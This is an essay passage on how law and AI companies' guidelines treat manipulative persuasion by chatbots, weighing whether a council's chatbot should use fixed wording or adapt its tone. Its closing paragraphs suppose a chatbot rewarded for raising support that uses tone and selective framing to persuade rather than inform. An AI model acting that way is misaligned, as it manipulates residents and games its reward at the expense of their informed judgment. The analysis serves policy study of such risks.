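The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. It covers AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. (The 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote is almost the same, but lacks the word "reasonably".)

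This wording doesn't distinguish arguments from delivery, so a misleading choice of true facts could in principle count as a deceptive technique. But the requirement of significant harm excludes most of what the council's chatbot might do. The rule would be more likely to apply to a lender's chatbot that used four true facts to sell somebody a ruinous loan.

AI companies' own documents go further on the selection of arguments. An earlier Model Spec, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, barred models from lying "either by making untrue statements or by omitting important context". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the October 2026 version, models should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer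 that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. The council could therefore still ask for an advocate, at least under this default.

The same OpenAI update retires most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer, which is the opposite of holding delivery fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new document similar to the old one overall. He quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

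Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It counts creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing as deception. It allows appeals to emotion where they are accurate and relevant, and rejects techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that Claude may not always match these ideals, and that some of its specialized models don't fully fit the document.

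Both companies thus leave tone largely free and try to restrict the impression a message creates. This impression is harder to check than whether a chatbot used approved sentences, but restricting it covers misleading choices of arguments, which fixing the delivery does not.

### The case for letting delivery vary

The companies have a good reason to leave tone free, since a fixed text doesn't inform everyone equally. "Cut nitrogen dioxide on the street by an estimated 12%" is clear to a chemistry teacher but may mean nothing to a sixteen-year-old. A resident who can't follow the arguments is more likely to just count them or trust whoever wrote them. Even the FDA's neutrality rule requires "consumer-friendly" language, as quoted in CM Law Library's *FDA Final Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements*. A good explanation also addresses what each reader has misunderstood,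 and no one can write that in advance for everyone.

Removing emotion can also distort judgment. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that sound deliberation includes relevant emotional information, and they cite research in which telling people to "be rational" could steer them away from the choices that served them best. The Supreme Court made a related point in *Old Chief*. It kept out the details of the assault but accepted that prosecutors may usually prove a crime with vivid evidence instead of bare admissions, because "a syllogism is not a story". Jurors may need the story to understand what they are deciding. Similarly, a resident who has never seen an asthma attack may underestimate how serious one is when she reads "31 children have gone to hospital".

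The council can partly answer this objection by offering several fixed versions of each argument, such as a short one, a detailed one and one in Polish, and letting the resident choose. It could also let a model explain the arguments freely, provided that the model's reward depended on how well residents understood both sides afterwards. A warm tone that only raised support would then not increase the reward. The test questions would have to cover both sides, since a quiz about the benefits of cleaner air would still reward one-sided explanations.

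How strictly the council should fix delivery therefore depends on what the chatbot is rewarded for. A chatbot rewarded for accuracy or for residents' understanding has much less reason to misuse tone, so fixing its wording would mostly make it worse at explaining. As long as the chatbot is rewarded for increasing support, any freedom in how it explains also lets it persuade by means other than the choice of arguments, so the council should keep the wording fixed even though some residents will understand less.
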